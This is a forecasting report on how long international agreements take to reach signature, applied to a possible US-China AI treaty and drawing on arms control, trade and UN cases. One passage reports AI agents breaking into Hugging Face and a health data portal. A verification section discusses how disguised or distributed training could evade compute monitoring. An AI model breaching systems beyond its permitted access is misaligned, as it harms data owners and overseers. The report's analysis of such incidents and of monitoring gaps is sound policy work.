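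On balance, the November 2026 decision counts as declared intent, though this is a judgement call. The governments agreed to write an instrument on a named subject by a stated time, but they deliberately removed the word "negotiate", so a stricter reader would say that there is still no declared intent. If the decision counts, the talks are an open case that was 14 days old on 5 December 2026. Either way, this mandate alone took more than 12 years if the count begins in 2014.

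Governments adopt CCW protocols at a conference rather than signing them, and each state later notifies the UN that it agrees to be bound. So a forecast question that requires signatures could resolve "no" even if the talks produced a binding protocol. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban negotiated their treaty that way.

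### The AI summits: declarations without a promise to negotiate

Since 2023, governments have held AI summits that produce declarations within a few days. None of the main declarations announced an intention to negotiate a treaty.

| Summit | Main promises | US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Study the risks of the most advanced AI, develop national policies and meet again | Both joined |
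| Seoul, May 2024 | Cooperate on safety research and work on shared risk thresholds | US only |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | China only |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Widen access to AI and cooperate through voluntary initiatives | Both joined |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration about five months after the British government announced the summit. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but left each country to decide its own policies. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025.

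At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement. China joined neither. The ministers said they would work on thresholds for severe AI risks, meaning levels at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. None of the other three summits came closer to setting governments a joint task with a deadline. But the ministers did not promise to negotiate an agreement, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

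In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement that about 60 other participants, including China, signed. The United Kingdom had started the summit series only 15 months earlier. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation.

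The United States, the United Kingdom, China and dozens of other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It dealt mainly with access and economic benefits, and its initiatives were explicitly voluntary. Rivals can endorse such a text more easily than one that limits what they can build.

Governments usually let the host list them as supporters of these declarations, though news reports often say they "signed" them. The declarations are therefore political commitments, not signed texts. They show how quickly governments can agree on general language when a summit date is approaching, but there is no declared intent from which to measure the time to a treaty.

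### The UN panel and dialogue: 17 months to appoint the experts

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three years after Guterres proposed one. In this non-binding agreement on digital technology, governments promised to create an independent scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on how to govern it.

UN member states needed another 338 days to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. In a General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025, they gave the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and asked it for annual reports summarising the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The panel cannot set rules for governments. Member states also scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York.

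The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, almost 17 months after the compact, with the United States voting against. The Geneva dialogue was due about 21 months after the compact. Much of this time went to procedural questions, such as who would choose the experts and how to balance regions.

These dates measure how long the UN took to set up institutions, not how long governments took to sign an agreement. The panel could shorten a later negotiation by settling some technical questions in advance, as seismologists did for the Comprehensive Test Ban. But governments have given neither body a mandate to draft a treaty. The General Assembly could appoint the panel by majority vote, without American consent, whereas a bilateral agreement can't be signed if either government refuses.

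### What one finished treaty can say about the next

| Effort | Start | Position on 5 December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Drafting, early 2022 (preparatory work, September 2019) | Signed 5 September 2024, not in force | 2 years 8 months (5 years) |
| Autonomous weapons | Mandate, 21 November 2026 (expert group, December 2016) | **Open** | 14 days so far (almost 10 years) |
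| AI summits | No declared intent to negotiate | Four sets of unsigned declarations | Not measured |
| UN scientific panel | Compact, 22 September 2024 | Members appointed February 2026 | Almost 17 months |
| UN global dialogue | Compact, 22 September 2024 | First session scheduled for July 2026 | About 21 months |

Only the first two rows concern the writing of an international instrument, and only the first has produced a signed text. That took 32 months, which may not be typical of AI treaties. One signature in 32 months is an average hazard of about 3.1% a month. If the hazard were constant at that level, the chance of signature within a year would be 32%.

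That estimate can change by a factor of four depending on when the autonomous weapons talks are counted as starting. Counting them from November 2026 adds only two weeks without a signature and hardly changes the result. Counting them from the expert group in December 2016 adds about 120 months, for a total of one signature in 152 months. The chance of a signature then falls to about 0.7% a month, or about 8% within a year.

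Even without this problem, a single duration is very weak evidence of how long treaties usually take. Even if an unsigned treaty really had the same chance of being signed every month, one might take 32 months because that is typical, or because its negotiators were unusually lucky or unlucky. Based on that one duration, the usual 95% confidence interval for the chance of signature within a year would run from about 1% to 75%.

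The Council of Europe convention is also an unusual case. An established organisation managed the drafting, China took no part, and the negotiators excluded national defence and let governments choose how to regulate most companies. A US-China treaty would have no such organisation to manage the drafting, and it might have to cover defence and settle how to regulate companies. But only two governments would need to agree.

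Even with a second finished treaty, there would be only a 50% chance that the true median lay between the two treaties' durations, by the same reasoning as for the six US-China agreements.

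## What makes negotiations short or long?

The security and AI agreements described so far are too few to separate one cause of delay from another. Trade agreements provide enough cases for statistical tests, because governments sign them often and usually announce when talks begin. But trade negotiators rarely have to worry that the other side is hiding weapons, so these cases are only a partial guide to arms control.

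### What the large samples found

Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, used news archives to work out the dates of 88 regional trade agreements. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, built a larger set of 198. Hutt's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* reports that Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel timed 20 bilateral US trade agreements in a study for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 multilateral agreements, including some on security.

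| Study | Agreements | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade agreements, 1988 to 2009 | Announcement that talks will start, to agreement on a deal | Mean 28 months |
| Freund and McDaniel | 20 US trade agreements | Launch of talks to signature | Mean 18 months, range 4 to 38 |
| Lechner and Wüthrich | 198 trade negotiations after 1990 | Start of talks to signature | Mean 30 months, median 21, range 26 days to almost 14 years |
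| Simonelli | 168 multilateral agreements | Length of negotiations | Depends on the subject and on who made the first proposal |

Moser and Rose measure from a declared intent to the point when the governments reach a deal, which is often weeks or months before they sign. In the largest trade sample, the mean is nine months longer than the median because a few negotiations lasted much longer than the rest. Australia and South Korea took 5,072 days, while India and Sri Lanka took 26.

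The American list is the easiest to compare with a deadline because Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* gives all 20 durations. The governments signed four of the agreements within a year and 16 within two. If the timing of a US-China agreement followed the same pattern as these trade agreements, and the two governments were certain to sign eventually, the chance of a signature would be 20% within one year and 80% within two.

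That second condition matters because all three trade samples leave out talks that failed and slow talks that had not finished when the researchers collected their data. Moser and Rose's sample ends in 2009, so it could include an agreement whose talks began in January 2007 only if those talks took less than three years.

Moser and Rose found that talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Their coefficients imply that doubling the number of countries cuts the monthly chance of a deal (the hazard) by about 36%, and that spreading the same number of countries across regions halves it. Talks between the United States and China would involve only two countries, which should shorten them, but the two are in different regions. Richer and more open economies finished sooner. The amount the partners traded with each other made no measurable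 difference, so the size of the US-China economic relationship may not be much help in forecasting how long their talks would take.

In Simonelli's sample, negotiations on security took longer when an intergovernmental organisation had made the first proposal, while negotiations on other subjects took less time. The summary gives no average duration for security agreements, so the best figures are still the medians from the earlier tables, which are 34 months for agreements between Washington and Moscow and 33 months for the multilateral treaties.

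Lechner and Wüthrich also measured how much of each agreement was new to its signatories by counting, out of 152 possible provisions, those in which a country promised more than it ever had before. When 10% of the provisions were new, their model predicted 789 days for a fairly democratic group of countries and 985 for a less democratic one. The democracies lost this advantage once about 19% of the provisions were new, and were especially slow on services, investment, intellectual property and standards. The likely reason is that elected leaders want a quick success to show voters but worry about promises whose effects voters can't foresee. Nearly every provision of a US-China treaty on AI would be new to both sides, but the statistical result is hard to apply directly because only one of the two is a democracy, and broader agreements did not take longer among autocracies.

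### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) offers an explanation for why two governments that both want an agreement would put off signing one. In the model, both governments prefer either of two deals to none, but each likes a different one better, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. Once they have a deal, each is tempted to cheat, but the threat that the other will stop cooperating deters them.

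That threat works best when both governments expect the agreement to matter for many years. Scholars had therefore thought that a long future made cooperation easier, but Fearon showed that it also makes bargaining harder. If a deal will last for decades, getting better terms matters much more than avoiding another few months of delay.

If the governments don't agree at once, the expected delay in years is

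(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* is the share of the yearly benefit that one government gets under its preferred deal, and *y* is its share under the other deal. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the governments value a benefit that arrives a year later. Their yearly costs of having no agreement are *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>. Invented numbers can illustrate how the delay changes with these values.

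| Case | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Split of 60-40 or 40-60, discount rate of 10%, cost of 0.5 each | 13 months |
| Same, but governments discount the future by only 5% | 27 months |
| Same as the first case, but the split is 70-30 or 30-70 | 30 months |
| Same as the first case, but the cost of having no agreement doubles | 9 months |

In this model, each side's chance of giving in stays constant over time, which is one of the few theoretical reasons to use a constant hazard.

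Fearon also argued that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they could not monitor or enforce. Many such agreements are never negotiated, so looking only at negotiations that took place would understate how much of an obstacle monitoring is.

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested Fearon's argument about duration in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, they compared those with an end date, or an otherwise short expected life, with the rest. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate, as Fearon's argument predicts. But governments may include end dates more often when the subject is simple or the stakes are low, so adding one to an agreement that is hard to negotiate might save much less than half the time.

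Even so, an end date is one of the easier things negotiators can try. A two-year AI agreement would not bind either government for long to terms it might regret as the technology changed, but the two governments would soon have to negotiate again.

### A recent crisis

In Fearon's model, a crisis speeds up agreement by making it worse to have none. Governments took 128 days to open the Chernobyl conventions for signature, which fits this well. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as two more examples. They say both led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

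A crisis seems to shorten negotiations most when there is something simple to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Hot Line soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but they went on arguing about test ban inspections for months. People remember such crises partly because cooperation followed. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the two militaries took until 2014 to sign rules for such encounters.

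AI agents have already caused some alarm. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. Both incidents were far less severe than Chernobyl, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to a serious AI accident.

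### An existing draft

Negotiators who adapted START I finished New START in 372 days, while START I itself took nine years. A model text may therefore save time, but the evidence from trade agreements is less clear. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries with similar earlier agreements were more likely to start negotiating with each other. Once negotiations had begun, large differences between those earlier agreements did not significantly lengthen the talks.

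Negotiations that start from a template may be shorter partly because the governments tend to agree already on much of the substance. Before the New START talks, for example, the United States and Russia had already accepted the idea of inspecting each other's missiles. A template would help less if two governments disagreed on such a basic point.

Experience did matter in one way, as talks took about 64% longer, other things being equal, when at least one country was signing its first trade agreement. The United States and China have no earlier bilateral AI treaty to adapt. They could borrow from the Chernobyl notification convention or their own 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of military activities for a text on AI incidents, but they would have to write most of a text limiting the training of AI models from scratch.

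### Dropping the hardest clause

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest example. The governments left out underground tests, which let them sign it 56 days after the talks restarted. In Fearon's model, dropping a clause narrows the gap between the two sides' preferred deals. With the invented numbers above, narrowing the split from 70-30 to 60-40 cuts the expected delay from 30 months to 13.

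A single clause can delay an otherwise finished text. Lechner and Wüthrich write that Canada's demand to keep screening large foreign investments remained a problem until the last days of its trade talks with the United States. In 2015 the twelve countries negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership were still arguing in the final hours about how long drug companies could keep test data to themselves. Australia and New Zealand refused the long periods that the United States wanted.

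Negotiators can also keep a difficult clause and let governments suspend it in some circumstances. On Lechner and Wüthrich's scale of 0 to 5 for such escape clauses, each extra point was associated with talks about 11% shorter. On a similar scale for how strictly the use of escape clauses was limited, each extra point was associated with talks about 19% longer.

This result fits poorly with Fearon's argument that more durable agreements should be harder to negotiate, because escape clauses can help an agreement survive. But they also limit the harm from a bad deal, which may matter more to a government that is unsure how the agreement will turn out.

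In a US-China negotiation on AI, limits on training would be an obvious provision to drop, because they would affect both countries' most important companies and each government would want to verify the other's compliance. Dropping them would make a signature more likely, but the resulting text might not meet the terms of a forecasting question, so a forecaster should read those terms closely.

### Deadlines

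*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2013) models negotiations in which the parties face a fixed deadline and cannot commit to standing by an offer. In the model, some deals are reached gradually before the deadline, and then a cluster is reached right at it. The worse the consequences of having no deal, the more deals the parties reach and the larger the share they leave until the last moment.

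In this model, missing the deadline has real consequences, whereas many diplomatic deadlines are only targets that leaders can move. American and Russian inspections ended when START I expired, yet New START still wasn't ready on time, perhaps because the two presidents could promise to keep acting in the spirit of the old treaty.

Elections may work as deadlines too. In Freund and McDaniel's sample of 20 US agreements, those signed in a presidential election year, more than half of the total, took about 40% less time than the others. Their explanation is that presidents want to finish what they started. This is plausible, but in such a small sample a few quick agreements could account for much of the difference. Three of the four that took less than a year were also with monarchies (Jordan, Bahrain and Oman), and Freund and McDaniel estimate that negotiating with a monarchy cuts the time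 by about half.

If deals cluster around deadlines, a forecast that assumes the same chance of signing every month will be too low for months with a deadline and too high for the rest. Suppose a forecaster gives an agreement a 24% chance of being signed during the next year. Spread evenly, that is 2% a month. If half of the chance belongs to one month with a summit, that month gets 12% and each of the others about 1%. A question that closes the week before the summit should then get a much lower forecast than one that closes the week after.

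### A change of leaders

New leaders often delay talks at first. They may order a policy review, as George H. W. Bush did during the START negotiations, or reopen terms their predecessor had settled, as Jimmy Carter did with the Vladivostok accord.

Political uncertainty inside a country, including leadership transitions and social unrest, can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The INF treaty seems to be an example. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Soviet political leaders in the mid-1980s stopped accepting their military's objections to inspections because they had concluded that the generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence rather than Soviet military power.

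A new leader may need six months to review a negotiation and then offer something the previous leader never would have. The next scheduled change of US president is in January 2029, so it is not a reason to forecast either a delay or a new offer in 2027.

### Verification

Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so rarely agree to limit weapons when an arms race costs both sides so much. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a government can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in.

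One argument is that inspections reveal too much. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack it. An arms agreement therefore has to let each side detect cheating without revealing enough to endanger the other, and sometimes no set of inspections can do both.

One model shows when two governments can do without inspections. One government monitors the other, rewards it for complying, and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. The deal holds only if the reward, weighted by the chance of detection, is worth at least as much as the expected gain from arming in secret. Better satellites or spies raise the chance of detection, so they can make an agreement possible even if neither government's intentions have changed.

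The historical evidence fits quite well with the idea that states agree more readily to arms limits when compliance can be checked without exposing their weaknesses. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but not land or air forces. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because some of its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had improved by then.

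This problem can also delay an agreement that is possible, as it did in the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round, the two sides settled on intrusive inspections of one missile production site. American engineers designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, arguments over verification held up the treaty even after the governments had agreed on its limits.

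These are case studies, so other explanations are hard to rule out. The INF inspections became narrower at about the same time as the Soviet leadership changed its mind, and either change might have been enough to allow an agreement. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement mainly because its inspections are too weak to satisfy them, and that the inspections are weak because stronger ones would be dangerous.

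In Lechner and Wüthrich's trade sample, stronger procedures for settling disputes had no significant effect on the length of talks. Arms control differs because enforcing an agreement can require a government to open military sites to a rival, while a trade tribunal mostly examines laws and commercial records.

### How long would verification of AI limits take to prepare?

Checking a limit on AI training would raise the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments don't want arms control to restrict the civilian ones. The chips that train a prohibited AI model could also run hospital software or a company's chatbot. An inspector who could see everything on them might learn commercial and military secrets.

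*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into steps. Inspectors first find the AI chips, then set aside sites too small for a large training run and check what the remaining sites are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre records how its chips are used over time. Inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work on computers that both governments trust, and check that any chip time the records don't explain is too short for a prohibited run.

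Several other studies estimate how ready such methods are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that governments could introduce quickly.

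| Method | Preparation | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspectors counting chips and installing cameras | Could start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checking the location, users and uses of exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Adding secure processors to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
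| Verifying rules for AI work in data centres | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Building meters into new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years for wide deployment | Ansari |

The verification methods available now depend on governments allowing access or people being willing to talk. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblowers could provide some assurance, but how much would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. This is technically true, but access is also what a government with military secrets in its data centres would be most reluctant to give.

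Meters inside chips could reveal less, but they are much further off. Ansari uses an estimate from earlier work: if leading chip companies had begun development in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would finish between October 2027 and April 2030, and the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. AI tools might now shorten the design work, but they would do less to speed up replacing chips already in use.

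Some software methods are less advanced than they look. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but those tests involved cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people trying to disguise their work.

Secret data centres are even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that monitoring could cover most large sites but not rule out forbidden research in small hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites one analysis showing that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The smallest detectable size is unknown. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be combined for one large training run.

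Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres, even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their estimate of a few years depends on serious effort, including building special hardware and a data centre that both sides could inspect.

That effort has only begun. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering company that builds such tools, so it has an interest in promoting them. It describes its own pilot on one rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing its methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. These experiments are useful, but they are far from a system that the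 US and China could rely on.

The engineering may not be the slowest part. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could arise before technical limits do. It does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group with Chinese and Western members, have started to examine what the two countries could verify together.

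The governments could still sign a treaty before the technology is ready, with limits that take effect only once the monitoring works. But by Fearon's argument, they would have little reason to bargain seriously unless both expected it to work eventually. To sign in 2027, they would have to base that expectation on small pilots and reports, or accept inspectors in their data centres.

### Agreements that need little or no verification

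The delay is much less of a problem for agreements that don't restrict what either country can build. Harack and colleagues rated six examples.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
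| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Politically, a country that shares knowledge or chips must be willing to risk their misuse. For the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China, this is a large obstacle to transferring chips and a smaller one to sharing information about risks.

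A promise to warn each other about AI incidents is easier to arrange than the emergency system in the table, which would have to detect the emergencies itself. The two governments could exchange warnings without inspecting anything, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages.

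## How often does declared intent fail to produce a text, or miss its deadline?

A list of signed treaties leaves out negotiations that collapsed or have stalled, so it makes signing look faster and more certain than it is.

Counting only signed agreements can greatly understate how long agreements take, as the record between Washington and Moscow shows. Their ten signed agreements took a median of 34 months, but the two governments also held or promised talks on at least six subjects that produced no text. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, talks on a complete test ban, chemical weapons, anti-satellite weapons, arms sales and naval forces in the Indian Ocean all stopped without a signed agreement. In March 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III treaty, which their governments never completed. Including these six raises the median to more than six and a half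 years, the midpoint between the eighth and ninth fastest of the sixteen, which took 2,266 and 2,579 days.

### Six treaties that governments have not signed

| Proposed agreement | Declared intent | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | June 1946 (US proposal only) | No consensus; the UN commission suspended its work in 1949 | 3 years |
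| Ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 16 December 1993 | Negotiations have not properly begun | Almost 33 years, open |
| Inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention | September 1994 | The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 | 6 years 10 months |
| Convention against human cloning | December 2001 | Non-binding declaration, March 2005 | 3 years 3 months |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | Talks resume in March 2027 | 4 years 9 months, open |
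| Successor to New START | None made jointly | The old treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | 10 months since expiry |

Two of the six do not meet the definition of declared intent. One, the Baruch Plan, was an American proposal whose terms the Soviet Union never accepted. It would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority, and the United States would have dismantled its weapons only once it was sure the Soviet Union could not build any.

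The successor to New START is harder to classify, because the evidence of shared intent is one government's account of a private conversation rather than a joint promise to negotiate. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Washington instead stressed that China had to be included. American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a possible multilateral treaty (Fakti.bg, *Reuters*, 2026), but by August Washington was declining a dialogue under current conditions (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The two governments had still concluded nothing by 30 November (UA.News, *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*, 2026).

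The cloning talks failed even though almost every government wanted to ban the cloning of babies. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The General Assembly settled for a declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

Negotiations on a plastics treaty have missed their target date but are continuing. Governments agreed in March 2022 to negotiate a binding instrument and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. Their session in Busan, South Korea, ended on 1 December 2024 without a treaty, according to The Standard's *Oil producers stand in the way of a global treaty*. Another session in Geneva failed in August 2025, and the chair then resigned. The only formal session since, on 7 February 2026, lasted one day and dealt with organisational business such as electing a new chair,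 according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*.

About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The new chair, Julio Cordano, has written a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would put production outside the treaty's scope, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Delegates plan to discuss it in the second week of December 2026, before negotiations resume in Nairobi in March. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that Cordano thinks a deal is possible there, though a chair has an incentive to say so. The guide has already angered environmental groups and some negotiators who want limits on production.

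### The fissile material treaty: almost 33 years of trying to start

A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban producing more highly enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons, which need such material to explode. President Clinton proposed this ban to the UN General Assembly in September 1993, and on 16 December the Assembly recommended negotiating a treaty, with no votes against. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, the resolution called for a treaty that would be "internationally and effectively verifiable".

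The Conference on Disarmament asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out how its members wanted to negotiate. *The Shannon Mandate* (Shannon, 1995) describes numerous consultations and five formal reports during 1994. On 24 March 1995, 15 months after the resolution, Shannon presented a mandate that everyone accepted. It didn't settle whether the treaty would cover existing stocks as well as future production, but any delegation could raise the question once talks began.

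This compromise made the mandate possible and left the main dispute for later. Pakistan has a smaller stock of fissile material than India and fears that a ban covering only new production would make its disadvantage permanent.

Members had earlier disagreed about verification, and China and Russia had wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*. Johnson (1998), in *FMT*, reports that the Conference did not set up the committee provided for in Shannon's mandate until August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and only weeks before the annual session closed. The Conference needs consensus on a new programme of work each year. It failed to agree on one in 1999, and the committee lapsed.

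In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, set a goal of finishing the cut-off treaty within five years. China and Russia dropped their demand for parallel space talks in August 2003. Less than a year later, the United States said it no longer believed such a treaty could be verified, and in 2006 it presented a draft with no verification provisions. Most other members found the draft inadequate.

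Barack Obama reversed the American position in April 2009. On 29 May the Conference adopted its first programme of work in a decade, which included a group to negotiate the treaty. Pakistan then objected to carrying out the programme, and the group never met. In 2010 the General Assembly urged the Conference to begin negotiations, by a vote of 179 countries in favour and only Pakistan against.

Pakistan is not the only obstacle, as its ambassador pointed out in 2012. China and Iran also withheld support from a compromise in 2007, and Egypt helped Pakistan block another in 2013. Several governments that are much more supportive of the treaty, such as Switzerland's, also want it to deal with existing stocks.

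Norway suggested negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban had done. Pakistan replied that it would neither oppose nor join such talks. Negotiating without Pakistan would achieve less than negotiating the landmine ban without its opponents did, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already bars most countries from producing fissile material for weapons. The new obligations would fall mainly on the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers a cut-off of little value unless all or most of them take part.

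Expert groups have continued to discuss the subject since then, but no negotiation has started. In March 2022 the Conference formally recognised its "longstanding impasse" in a decision included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). Twelve countries, including the United States, Britain and France, formed a group of "friends" of the treaty in September 2024. China, Russia, India and Pakistan are not members. Pakistan held the Conference's last presidency of 2026, and its representative defended the Conference by comparing it to a bus that is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

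In the spring of 1995, a unanimous resolution, an agreed mandate and the support of a US president made it reasonable to expect a treaty within a few years, although governments had agreed only to discuss the hardest question and any of them could stop the discussion.

Some of the restraint the treaty was meant to bring happened without it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and outside experts widely believe that China stopped too. A question about whether governments will stop doing something can therefore resolve differently from one about whether they will sign a treaty.

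### Targets met and missed

| Agreement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1996 | Met |
| Landmine ban | End of 1997 | Met |
| Cluster munitions ban | End of 2008 | Met |
| Fissile material cut-off | 2005 | Missed, talks not begun |
| New START | 5 December 2009 | Missed by 124 days |
| Phase One trade deal | 1 March 2019 | Missed by 320 days |
| Pandemic agreement | May 2024 | Adopted a year late, not yet open for signature |
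| Plastics treaty | End of 2024 | Missed, no text |

Governments met three of these eight targets. The fraction is not a reliable base rate, because people remember and write about missed deadlines more than met ones. Governments met the three targets by bypassing the countries that objected. The landmine and cluster munitions groups negotiated without the largest military powers. India blocked the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it.

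A Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 1995 set the 1996 target for the test ban and called for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of the fissile material talks. Negotiators had already been working on the test ban for more than a year, and they finished on time. The fissile material talks have still not begun.

The pandemic agreement is harder to classify. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate it by May 2024. They adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, so negotiations took about 40% longer than planned. To adopt it, they left out the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. African countries in particular want assured access to those products, while European governments with large drug industries warn that compulsory sharing would discourage research.

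Countries can't sign the pandemic agreement until they have agreed on an annex containing those rules. Members missed their May 2026 target for the annex, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). In November they said they were committed to finishing it for May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Leaving out underground explosions let governments sign the Partial Test Ban within weeks, but postponing the hardest part of the pandemic agreement has produced only an adopted text, with no signatures five years after the declared intent.

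### "90 deals in 90 days"

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from nearly every country. A week later he suspended many of them for 90 days so that governments could negotiate, and his adviser Peter Navarro spoke of "90 deals in 90 days". Navarro's boast provides a recent test of how quickly this administration turns announcements into texts, though it wasn't a declared intent in this report's sense because no other government had promised anything.

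The Trump administration had only two preliminary trade deals ready by the 90-day deadline in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*. Judging by the tracker's dates, these were with Britain and Vietnam. The Vietnamese text did not appear until late October. The British text was published before the deadline but stated that it was not legally binding, so the administration had no binding agreement after 90 days.

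Most of the later announcements were frameworks, usually joint statements or fact sheets that set tariff rates and listed subjects for further negotiation. They are closer to agreements in principle than to signed texts. The full agreements are binding, according to the US trade representative's office, and Congress has no role in them.

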